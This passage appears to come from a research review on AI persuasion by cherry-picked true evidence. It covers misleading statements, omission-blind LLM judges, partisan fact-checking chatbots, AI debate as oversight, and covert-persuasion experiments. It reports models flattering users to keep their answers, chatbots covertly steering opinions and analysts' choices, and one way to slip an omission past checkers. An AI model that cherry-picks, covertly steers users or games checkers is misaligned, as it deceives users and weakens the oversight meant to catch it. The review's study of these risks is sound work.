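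The count of 51 is also uncertain. Two researchers independently labelled a sample of conversations, and their agreement on misleading statements was only 0.36, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on every other label was at least 0.48. To decide whether a true statement misleads, a reader has to judge what a listener will infer from it, and careful readers can differ.

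Participants were more likely to be persuaded in conversations with misleading statements, even after the researchers accounted for false statements and other tactics. This is a correlation, and the direction of cause is unclear. When arguing for wrong answers, the newer GPT-5 used misleading statements in 84% of conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5, while the two made false statements about equally often.

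#### When the truth has an advantage

Jones and colleagues' results help to explain why GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories as effectively as it argued against them. They pooled the conversations in which the adviser's earlier record could not distort the comparison, and found that language models arguing for the right answer had an advantage over those arguing for a wrong one only when people were already confident. The estimated advantage was about one percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their original answer. It rose to about 17 points among those who were 90% confident, mainly because people who were confident and correct were hard to mislead.

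Costello and colleagues accepted only people who were unsure, and these people may have known too little to notice a false claim. People who know a subject well might resist false claims better, but their knowledge may help them less against true ones.

The models struggled to defend some wrong answers. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days reaches half its final size. The right answer is day 9, and a model assigned to argue for day 5 openly gave up that position in 54% of conversations. Similarly, accurate facts led GPT-4o away from the conspiracy theory it was supposed to promote.

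This may become a weaker safeguard. GPT-5 gave up its position in none of its 702 conversations, while GPT-4.5 had given up in 4.6% of the conversations where it argued for a wrong answer. The GPT-4.5 figure excludes the sourdough question, which the researchers had dropped before they tested GPT-5. A model that follows instructions more closely is more useful both to an honest user and to someone who wants a one-sided case.

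### Slanted summaries of historical events

The persuaders in these experiments were all assigned a side, but a text can also shift opinions without appearing to argue for one. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) found that accurate AI-written summaries of historical events shifted readers' opinions. In the title, "latent" bias refers to a slant already present in the model, and "prompting" bias to one introduced by a user's instructions.

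Any short history leaves out most of what happened. A summary of a general strike, for example, could focus on the workers' grievances or on the disruption in the city, and every sentence in either version could be true. A reader who asks for a summary also has less reason to be on guard than someone who knows a chatbot is trying to persuade them.

This makes the study relevant to cherry-picking, but summaries can also differ in tone and emphasis, so two summaries with the same facts could still leave readers with different opinions. People can also reasonably disagree about whether a strike was justified, so a change of opinion does not by itself show that a summary misled anyone.

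### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have given a model a large collection of evidence to search, limited it to true statements and measured what people believed afterwards. Costello and colleagues limited their model to true statements and measured people's beliefs, but the model had no collection to search. Hu and colleagues had agents select and arrange truthful posts from a fixed collection, but only language models read the results.

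*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) identifies a similar gap in persuasion research. According to the paper, unless experiments control which information a model can use, they cannot show whether it persuades by reasoning about what its listener knows, believes and wants (theory of mind) or by repeating memorised rhetoric. Studying cherry-picking requires the same control.

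Access to a large store of evidence could make an agent's truthful persuasion more or less effective. The agent might find many more favourable facts than GPT-4o could produce from memory, which would strengthen its case. Its searches might also return so much contrary evidence that it stopped arguing for the assigned conclusion, as GPT-4o did in about one conversation in seven.

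## What people and automated checkers can detect

Someone who suspects a chatbot has misled them will probably start by checking its claims. In the experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues counted about 37 checkable claims in each conversation with an unconstrained AI, and the median conversation in their first experiment lasted 14 minutes. Assuming each claim takes five minutes to check, checking all 37 would take just over three hours.

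A reader looking for false claims can save time by checking a few at random. If 30% of the claims are false, as in the most persuasive of the political conversations described earlier, five random checks will find at least one false claim 83% of the time. But if every claim is true, even a reader who spends the full three hours checking will find nothing wrong.

### Sampling the evidence store

A quicker test is to ignore the persuader's citations and read a few documents drawn at random from the evidence store. If 60% of the relevant documents oppose the conclusion, a random sample of five of them will include at least one opposing document about 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵). At five minutes per document, reading the sample takes 25 minutes.

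| Share of documents that oppose the conclusion | Chance that five random documents include one | Documents needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99% | 4 |
| 30% | 83% | 9 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |

Sampling works well when contrary evidence is common, but it is a poor way to find one decisive study among hundreds. A reader needs a targeted search for that.

Finding one opposing document is weak evidence of cherry-picking. The imagined antidepressant report cited 56 trials, four of them failures. If that proportion were representative, five random trials would include at least one failure 31% of the time, but two or more only 4% of the time. Five random trials from the FDA's full record would include two or more failures 81% of the time. A reader who finds two failures among five random trials therefore has good reason to doubt the report.

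Estimating the share of opposing documents takes more reading. A random sample of about 96 documents gives an estimate within ten percentage points of the true share about 95% of the time, and reading them takes eight hours at five minutes a document. The sample size comes from the usual formula, 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1², where 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, 0.25 is the largest variance a yes-or-no result can have, and 0.1 is the acceptable error. For an estimate within 20 points, 24 documents are enough.

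The required sample size hardly depends on the size of the store. A store of 1,000 documents requires a sample of 88, and a store of a million requires 96. A larger store therefore gives a persuader more favourable evidence to choose from while adding little work to random sampling.

This works only if the reader has access to the whole store of documents. Of the 77 antidepressant trials that reached journals, only four were reported as plain failures, so five random journal articles would include at least one of those four 24% of the time. The reader also has to identify the relevant documents and draw from them at random. The top five search results are not a random sample, because a ranking system chose them.

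The documents should also be independent of one another and of similar quality. If the 40% of documents that support a conclusion are large, careful trials and the 60% that oppose it are small, poor ones, the conclusion may still be right. A sample can show that a report left out a great deal, but the reader still has to judge whether the omissions were justified.

### How well people notice without checking

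People who don't check claims have to rely on their impression of the persuader. After each conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers had almost no relationship with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

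These results concern false statements, which a well-informed person could recognise as wrong. Nobody measured whether participants noticed missing evidence, but there is little reason to expect them to do better when no statement is false.

Knowing more about the issue beforehand offered some protection. The AI was more persuasive than humans by 5.4 points among better-informed participants and by 7.0 points among the others. These figures compare the AI with human persuaders and do not measure how far it moved each group, so they cannot establish how well knowledge protects people from AI persuasion in general. Jones and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They found that people who were confident and correct were hard to mislead.

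Readers are probably most likely to detect cherry-picking when they already know about the missing evidence. A psychiatrist who remembers a dozen failed antidepressant trials will be suspicious of a report that mentions four. Someone who knows how the drugs act on the brain but has never followed the trials may not notice the omission.

### Professionals who check AI's work

Professionals often question a chatbot about its answer before using it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, many asking the model to explain or justify its suggestions.

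When the consultants questioned an answer, GPT-4 tended to defend it with more statistics and other supporting information. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its original conclusion. It used a wider mix of appeals to logic, its own credibility and its rapport with the user as the questions continued. Defending an answer is a fault only when the answer is wrong, and Walsh gives no figure for how often the consultants accepted a wrong one. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may respond differently.

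The study still illustrates a problem with asking a persuader about its own evidence, because the persuader also selects the evidence in its reply. Walsh recommends checking facts outside the chat and using "judge agents", separate AI systems that criticise the first system's output.

Doctors have a similar task when they approve AI-drafted messages. *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) summarises a simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed draft replies to 18 patients. Four drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. Between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to address the errors adequately, and doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. According to Medical Economics, all but one doctor sent at least one reply that contained an error. Yet 75% of the doctors considered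 the drafts safe.

The doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each, as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. With so few doctors and only four faulty drafts, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. All the doctors also came from one hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*

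Doctors probably know what a reply to a patient should include, so they may notice gaps that a layperson reading about an unfamiliar subject would miss. Having the source may also help. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians who reviewed text alongside its source found 50.4% of omissions, though Fox and colleagues consider this figure optimistic.

### Why model judges miss omissions

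Fox and colleagues' study tests a model judge, a language model that reviews another system's output, on notes like those AI scribes write. An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the doctor's note. These notes make a good test because the transcript contains everything the note could have included, so researchers can establish exactly what was left out.

The benchmark contains 500 pairs of notes, each with an accurate note and a copy with one error. The researchers removed a fact from the copy in 298 pairs and added or altered one in the other 202. Fox and colleagues could not use doctors' own notes as the standard because all 98 they audited differed from the transcript in some important way. Removing a fact was also difficult because notes often contain the same fact more than once. In 44% of attempts to remove every trace of a fact, the edited note failed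 a later check, mostly because the fact still appeared somewhere or the text no longer read naturally.

They tested eight judge designs, which varied in whether the judge checked for completeness as well as accuracy, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. A design's result is the share of pairs in which it rated the faulty copy below the accurate note, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 0.5. The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

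In ordinary use, a judge sees one note without an accurate version to compare it with. Among the judges that gave scores, the best flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance. The judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts on completeness flagged 40–42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of complete ones.

This is probably because a judge can check for invented content by searching the transcript for support for each statement in the note, but an omission leaves no statement to look up. AbsenceBench, an earlier test outside medicine, found the same weakness even when models had both the original and the edited text. Marking each gap with a placeholder recovered much of the lost accuracy, but someone checking a real report doesn't know where the gaps are.

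Changing a model judge's instructions had little effect on its results for omissions. Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which runs the judge in production and had instructed it that omissions were not errors. Deleting that instruction lowered the judge's result on omissions from 0.518 to 0.505. Telling it to report important omissions raised the result only to 0.556.

The eight designs had to answer without a separate reasoning stage. Giving one of them a large reasoning budget raised its result from 0.57 to 0.67 on a smaller set of pairs. A judge running on one of Google's Gemini models also did better, at 0.68, and flagged about 20% of notes with omissions compared with 2% of complete ones. Some judges can therefore detect omissions better than chance, but all of them found added or altered content much more easily.

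### Listing the expected facts first

Judges improved more when they first listed the facts that a complete note should contain. In one version, a model reads only the transcript and lists about 39 facts, and a judge then looks for each one in the note. The judge answers specific questions, such as whether the note records the patient's allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, rather than the open question of whether anything is missing. Because the model that makes the list never sees the note, the note's emphasis cannot influence the list.

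On the smaller set of pairs, this raised the result for omissions from 0.57 to 0.79. When the judge received a similar list but gave one overall score, the result was only 0.63. Fox and colleagues attribute about a third of the improvement to the list itself and the rest to the separate answer about each fact.

The checker's accuracy also depends on how it combines those answers. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, so an average score barely changes when one fact is missing, however important that fact is. Fox and colleagues therefore had a model grade each fact's importance and flagged a note if any critical fact was missing.

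They also tested a cheaper version that uses a single request, in which a model with a large reasoning budget lists the facts and then checks them. The table compares both versions with the best of the eight designs, on the benchmark and on 261 notes from commercial AI scribes. An independent panel of models had verified an omission in 87 of the commercial notes and found no errors in the other 174.

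| Method | Benchmark notes with an omission flagged | Complete benchmark notes flagged | Commercial notes with an omission flagged | Commercial notes with no known error flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Separate list and checks | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| List and checks in one request | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

All three methods flagged more of the commercial notes, including those with no known error. Some of those flags may be correct, because the panel could have missed omissions. With a stricter threshold for the commercial notes, the single request flagged 32.2% of those with an omission and 5.2% of the others.

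The single request cost about five cents a note. The separate version cost 45 cents, but it names the missing fact, which gives a person something specific to check. It named the same missing fact as the panel in 34 of the 45 commercial notes it correctly flagged.

#### What the list still misses

Both versions did badly when a fact was missing from its main place in the note but appeared elsewhere, usually under another heading. The separate version flagged none of the 57 benchmark notes of this kind, and the single request flagged four. A persuader could exploit this by leaving a failed trial out of the summary and mentioning it once, deep in a long report. A check for whether the report mentions the trial would pass it, although few readers would see the mention.

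The separate version was also worse at finding added or altered content, scoring 0.66 compared with at least 0.79 for the eight simpler designs. An invented fact does not remove anything from the list, so anyone using this method would need another judge to look for false statements.

The results deserve some caution because Composo has a commercial interest in model judges, and the doctor who validated the benchmark co-wrote the paper. The separate version also resembles the procedure that created the benchmark, which might have given it an unfair advantage. However, a deliberately simple checker with its own instructions and fact lists also ranked notes with omissions below their complete versions about 80% of the time.

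Cherry-picking is also harder to detect than an omission from a medical note. A consultation yields a few dozen facts, and most of the important ones belong in the note. A report on thousands of documents has to omit nearly everything in them. Even in the medical test, when Fox and colleagues extended the flagging rule to less important facts, it caught 59.0% of notes with an omission but also flagged 35.7% of complete ones.

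The list must also come from a source outside the report, such as the FDA's record in the antidepressant case. When no such record exists, a random sample of the evidence store could serve as the list, and the checker could see whether the report accounts for each finding in it. Nobody appears to have tested this combination on deliberately cherry-picked reports.

### AI fact-checkers and political sides

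Many people already use chatbots as fact-checkers. On the social network X, for instance, they can ask Grok or Perplexity about a post. But these chatbots also select their evidence, and people may distrust one that seems to favour the other political side.

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested two chatbots running on GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning news outlets, such as The Guardian and MSNBC, and the other only right-leaning ones, such as Fox News and Breitbart. Each had instructions to reflect its side's principles and to cite fact-checking organisations such as Snopes where possible.

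The 705 American participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale. They then questioned a chatbot about each headline and rated the headline again. In one experiment, 412 people used both chatbots, each for half of the headlines. In the other, 293 people chose one chatbot for all eight.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, both chatbots used | Change in trust, chatbot chosen |
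|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Participants usually moved their ratings towards the chatbot's verdict, even when it was wrong. No group rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot, but re-rating alone would not explain why trust rose after one verdict and fell after the other. A verdict of "unverifiable" usually lowered trust, and in one of the experiments this included trust in true headlines. If people react the same way to an honest report of mixed evidence, they may reject a claim that is only uncertain.

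The chatbot's politics made little difference. But when participants used both chatbots and one correctly judged a true headline far from their own politics, their trust rose less if they also saw that chatbot as politically distant than if they saw it as closer to the middle. He and colleagues found no such pattern for false headlines.

The chatbots classified most headlines correctly even with restricted sources. The left-leaning one was right about 88–91% of true headlines and 90–91% of false ones, and the right-leaning one about 80–86% and 85–91%. But each headline had a known answer, and fact-checking organisations had already covered many of them. A chatbot could classify every headline correctly and still give a one-sided account of immigration or taxation, because its outlets might report different true facts from those reported by outlets on the other side.

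When participants could choose, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. The choice screen listed examples of the outlets each chatbot would search. A reader who uses a chatbot to check a one-sided report may therefore pick one that leaves out the same evidence.

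## Whether an opposing advocate restores the missing evidence

A reader who cannot find the missing evidence might rely on an opposing advocate to find it, as courts already do. If one agent wrote the one-sided report on antidepressants, a critic could have a second agent search the FDA's records, and it would find the 48 trials that the first agent left out. An opponent has a stronger motive to look than a neutral checker does, and with AI, an opponent costs about as much to run as a persuader.

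### What the theory requires

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between parties brings out all the relevant facts. In their model, the decision maker can verify what the parties tell her. If she is sophisticated and knows what they want and what they could have told her, she may not need competition, because she can assume that whatever a party withholds would hurt its case. If she is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

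The main condition in *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) is that, whatever the truth is, at least one party must want it known. Two companies whose drugs share a side effect may both prefer to keep quiet about it, even if they compete fiercely.

Gentzkow and Kamenica also give an example in which competition makes patients worse informed. Two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working for any patient. Half of the patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy a drug only if the chance that it will work for them is above 50%. Each company can either let patients find out whether its drug would work for them or reveal nothing.

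- If neither reveals anything, only the less demanding half buy, and each company sells to 25% of patients.
- If one company reveals and the other does not, the first sells to the 20% its drug would help. The second sells to half of the remaining 80%, which is 40% of all patients.
- If both reveal, each sells to 34%.

Both companies would gain if each revealed whether its own drug works. But each does better by staying silent, whether its rival stays silent (25% against 20%) or reveals (40% against 34%), so patients learn nothing. If each company could also reveal whether its rival's drug works, full disclosure would be an equilibrium, meaning neither company would gain by changing only its own choice.

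The general condition is that each persuader can alone supply any extra information that all of them could supply together. When it holds, competing persuaders never leave the receiver with less information than they would if they coordinated. Two agents that can both search the same full evidence store meet this condition, but a company with unpublished trials and a critic with only the published ones do not.

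Adding rivals may also help. In the model in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), each sender discloses more as the number of senders grows, but disclosure becomes full only as that number approaches infinity. In a laboratory experiment also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye found that two competing senders together revealed more than one.

Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that disclosure is free, that the receiver can process everything without effort, and that nobody can drown out a rival with useless messages. A persuader who can produce a hundred pages in a few minutes puts the last two assumptions in doubt.

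### Judges who see only chosen quotations

The experiments closest to this situation come from research on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. A judge chooses between two answers to a question about a short science-fiction story that she cannot read. In a debate, two persuaders who have read the story argue for opposite answers. In consultancy, the comparison condition, a single persuader argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Software marks quotations that match the story's text, so the judge knows which ones are genuine. Persuaders can still lie in their own words, and they choose which genuine quotations the judge sees.

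*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human persuaders, most of them from New York University's debate team, and also tried GPT-4. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. The models in both experiments are now outdated. The table shows how often human judges chose the right answer.

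| Experiment | Persuaders | Two opponents | One adviser | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% | not tested |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% | 60% |

Michael and colleagues also examined why judges made mistakes. In 52% of the mistakes after sessions with a single human adviser, the judge had failed to draw out key evidence that the adviser was holding back. An opponent removes that problem, but in 46% of the mistakes after human debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. Each percentage is based on only about 25 mistakes.

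Debate probably didn't help judges in the GPT-4 experiments because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. When it argued alone for a wrong answer, judges were still right 87% of the time, so an opponent had little to correct. GPT-5 did not abandon its assigned position, which suggests that newer models are much better at defending wrong answers.

Khan and colleagues limited both debates and consultancies, in which a single adviser argues to the judge, to 900 words, so the advantage of debate did not come from extra reading. In tests with language models as judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. The model judges did even better when persuaders could show only quotations and make no arguments, which is the version closest to one cherry-picker facing another.

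A single passage often settles a question about a story, so the honest debater only has to find it. Few disputed scientific questions can be settled that way. Khan and colleagues leave open whether their method would work where debaters have to draw on a much larger body of evidence, such as the published literature.

### Claims about the real world

Judges in those experiments had no prior opinion about the stories. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested claims about COVID-19 on 68 Americans, half with mainstream beliefs about the disease and half with sceptical ones. The persuaders were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while with a single adviser it fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The gap in final accuracy between the two methods was 15 points among people with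 mainstream beliefs, but among sceptics it was under five points and could have been due to chance.

The newest human study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used Claude Opus 4.5 to argue about ten unfamiliar technologies, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. The researchers arranged the questions so that about half of the judges would start with a false general belief. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a session with one adviser.

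This is weaker support for debate than it appears. The debate group started below 50%, the result expected from guessing, so random answers the second time would have raised its score slightly. The two groups finished about nine points apart, which could easily be chance with 507 judgements spread over five experiments.

People who have an AI agent judge a debate for them may not benefit. In one of Carro and colleagues' comparisons, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79% (not a statistically significant drop).

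### False balance

False balance means presenting two sides as equally well supported when the evidence favours one. An opposing advocate can create it without saying anything untrue. If the claim is false, about 400 of the 1,000 documents in the earlier store support it and 600 oppose it. When two opposing persuaders each show ten documents for their own side, a reader who treats all twenty as a fair sample will give the claim a 50% chance of being true. That is much closer to the truth than the 98% she would reach after hearing only the persuader who supports the claim, but the full record would make her almost certain that the claim is false.

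She would see the same two lists if 990 of the 1,000 documents opposed the claim. To reveal the difference, the second persuader has to describe the whole store rather than give ten more examples. One way is to give a count that she can check with a random sample.

In Rahman and colleagues' study, 12–20% of judges who were initially right were wrong after hearing both sides debate, depending on how confident they were at the start. With a single adviser the range was 27–41%, but that adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Regrouping the published figures by whether the adviser was right gives a clearer comparison. Judges finished with the right answer in 84% of sessions when a single adviser argued for it, 37% when the adviser argued for a wrong one, and 70% after a debate.

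On those numbers, a single adviser would do better than a debate if it was right more than about 70% of the time (0.7 × 84 + 0.3 × 37 ≈ 70). This is a rough guide, since people might respond differently to an adviser they knew to be reliable. But it suggests that debate is most useful when nobody knows whether to trust the adviser, and may do harm on settled questions where a good adviser would report the consensus.

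In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 participants question a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. The participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall.

### Unequal opponents

In the story experiments, both debaters could read the whole text. In a real dispute, only one side may have a company's internal files, a paid database or a better model. If the FDA's records were private, the critic could say that antidepressant trials might be missing but could not show their results.

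An advocate with equal access to the evidence may still make worse use of it. Khan and colleagues and Michael and colleagues both found that when debates ended with the wrong answer, the most common problem was a poor case from the honest side, often because it chose weak quotations. The agents described earlier, which open few pages and skip files, would be unreliable opponents for the same reason.

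A model that argues both sides may also argue one better than the other. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) reports that debaters are more convincing when defending what they already believe. This advantage goes to the correct side only when the model's belief is correct.

The honest side also cannot count on the truth being easier to defend. Jones and colleagues found that arguing for the right answer gave language models a smaller advantage than it gave human persuaders, and they suggest this advantage may shrink further as models become more persuasive. In debates about stories, however, Khan and colleagues found that the correct side's advantage grew with the debaters' skill. An important difference is that Khan and colleagues' persuaders faced an opponent and could cite genuine quotations, whereas Jones and colleagues' advisers worked alone.

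Debaters can also become too skilled for the judge to assess reliably. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research that compared debate with other methods of supervising a stronger AI system. Debate had the highest success rate of the methods tested, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

### Reading two cases, or only one

Reading two opposing cases does not necessarily take longer than reading one. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human debates were about two-thirds as long as sessions with a single human adviser, because judges decided sooner. Judges could take an unanswered point more seriously when an opponent had had the chance to refute it. But some judges decided too soon. In a third of the mistakes after debates, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing her mind.

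Outside an experiment, reports have no length limit. Checking every claim made by one chatbot could take three hours, and adding an opposing chatbot would double that. The opposing chatbot could save the reader most of that time by identifying the one omission that matters, or add to it by answering every point with ten more, and the reader cannot tell in advance which it will do.

She also has to hear the opponent. Someone who asks an assistant a question usually gets one answer from one system, and most participants who could choose between partisan fact-checking chatbots picked the one closer to their own politics. She could ask the same assistant to argue the other side, as Recchia and colleagues did on their participants' behalf. But an assistant that has been cherry-picking would then be writing the opposing case too, and might write a weak one.

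### Opposing chatbots on the same political issue

No published experiment appears to have exposed people to opposing AI persuaders on the same political issue and measured whether the effects cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each chatbot one stance to promote. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the chatbots argued only for immigration or only against the minimum wage. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) includes 14,880 conversations in which a listener hears two users with opposing views, but language models play all three parts.

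In the experiments with expert persuaders, the AI at full speed was more persuasive than the slowed-down AI by roughly 2.6 points for each doubling of the claim count. If the extra claims caused that difference and opposing effects simply subtract, two equal chatbots would cancel each other out, and one that made twice as many claims as its rival would keep a lead of about 2.6 points. This is a guess, since both assumptions could be wrong. People might also remember only the side they already favoured, in which case average opinion would stay the same while individual opinions moved further apart.

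A rival can also weaken a persuader without supplying any missing evidence. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 people talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive. ChatGPT was trying to correct the misconception, so the warning protected a false belief. Such a warning takes one sentence to write, and it works whether or not the evidence it discredits was fairly chosen.

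## Influence in everyday use

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot or read what it wrote. Outside an experiment, a persuader first has to reach people and hold their attention. Researchers can estimate the effect on a whole population by multiplying the effect per conversation by the number of people reached, the share of them who stay for the conversation, and the share of the effect that lasts.

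### From one conversation to a population

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, some campaigns used AI agents to text with voters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the Democratic firm Vector Political sent more than 3 million texts, which led to more than 35,000 conversations. Suppose each text went to a different person, and each conversation was as persuasive as those in the 2024 US election experiment, which moved likely Trump voters by about four points out of 100. Suppose also that a third of the effect remained after a month, the figure David Rand gives for the United States in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025).

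| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People who receive a text | 3 million | 3 million people |
| Share who have a conversation | 1.2% | 35,000 people |
| Immediate effect | 4 points each | 140,000 points in total |
| Share of the effect left after a month | One third | 47,000 points in total |
| Average over everyone who received a text | | 0.016 points each |

If one in 25 of these 35,000 people changed their voting intention, as in the US experiment, that would be 1,400 people, or about 470 if only a third of the changes lasted. That might decide a very close local race, but nobody could detect it in a national result. Rand also warns that people may not vote the way they say they intend to.

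Some of these assumptions are generous. A text conversation may end after one reply, whereas the experiment's participants talked for about six minutes. Voters who answer a campaign's texts may also be mostly its supporters, whose views can shift little further in its favour. In the *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants averaged seven turns of conversation but needed only two to be paid. Payment alone therefore does not explain why they stayed, but they had signed up for a study.

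Doubling any one of the factors doubles the result, but some could increase much more than others. A chatbot that was twice as persuasive would raise the average from 0.016 points to 0.03. If everyone who received a text had a conversation, the average would be 1.3 points.

Reaching people also costs money, which limits how much a campaign saves by using AI. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that includes this cost and puts AI persuasion at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful, but far smaller than the fall in the cost of writing the messages.

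### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

An assistant that people already use every day has no difficulty reaching them. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether such an assistant could change opinions without announcing that it was trying to. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

- a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally
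- an unmodified chatbot
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

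On these figures, giving everyone the covert chatbot would have about the same average effect as having an open conversation with one user in eleven (0.034/0.36 ≈ 0.09). The covert effect may also be zero, because the estimate of 0.034 is smaller than the likely margin of error. If the three groups were equal, each would have about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of about 0.085 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow the margin, but probably not enough to rule out zero. The covert effect was still clearly much smaller than that of the open conversation.

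Kalla's experiment is the best available test of whether a chatbot can shift political opinions in the background of ordinary use. A small overall effect could mean that the policy seldom came up, or that the covert arguments were weak when it did. The difference matters for cherry-picking because someone who asks a deep research agent whether antidepressants work has chosen the topic and will read a whole report about it, so they would not be protected by the topic coming up rarely in ordinary use. The experiment also covered only one policy and did not compare selected evidence with a fair sample. In addition, the effect of the open conversation had less time to fade because that conversation came after the period of ordinary use.

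### Advice that people ask for

People seem easier to influence when they want help with the question itself. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* ("AI imperceptibly manipulates our decisions") describes an experiment by Anthropic in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to work out whether an advisory programme had made farms in a fictional co-operative more productive. The analysts had to choose a measure of productivity, a method of comparison, the scope of the evaluation and a way of weighting the data. Each choice had two defensible options, which could lead to different conclusions about the programme.

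The researchers tossed a coin to decide which options each agent would favour and did not tell the analysts. The agent had to argue persuasively without distorting the data, and to give up its position if the evidence favoured the other option. Analysts picked the agent's option 86% of the time. If they had ignored the agent, they would have matched its randomly assigned option about half the time. An agent that settled 72% of the choices and had no influence on the rest would produce the same 86% rate (0.72 + 0.28/2 = 0.86).

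Analysts who already had a view before consulting the agent switched in 60% of cases when its advice contradicted their view, and in 6% when it matched. Although 77% of the analysts reused the agent's arguments in at least one answer, only 15% said so. The agents had less influence on the final recommendation. When the agent's advice supported expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when its advice was against it. By then the analysts had their own results and a threshold to compare them with, though the agent's earlier advice could have affected those results.

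Both options were reasonable here, so following the agent was not a mistake. But a company that wanted its programme to look effective could set every agent to favour the flattering options. The analysts would then produce a biased body of work without anyone stating a falsehood. The researchers made the agents' preferences unusually strong to measure their influence, so the effect in ordinary work may be weaker.

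Labelling advertisements in a chatbot's answers may not help much. Inside Retail's *Has a chatbot slipped an ad into its response* reports a study in which 179 people did everyday online tasks with a chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot put product recommendations in its answers, with or without labelling them as advertisements. Half of those who received labelled advertisements said they had not noticed any. Many participants said the chatbot had influenced their decisions.

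### Why some researchers doubt the danger

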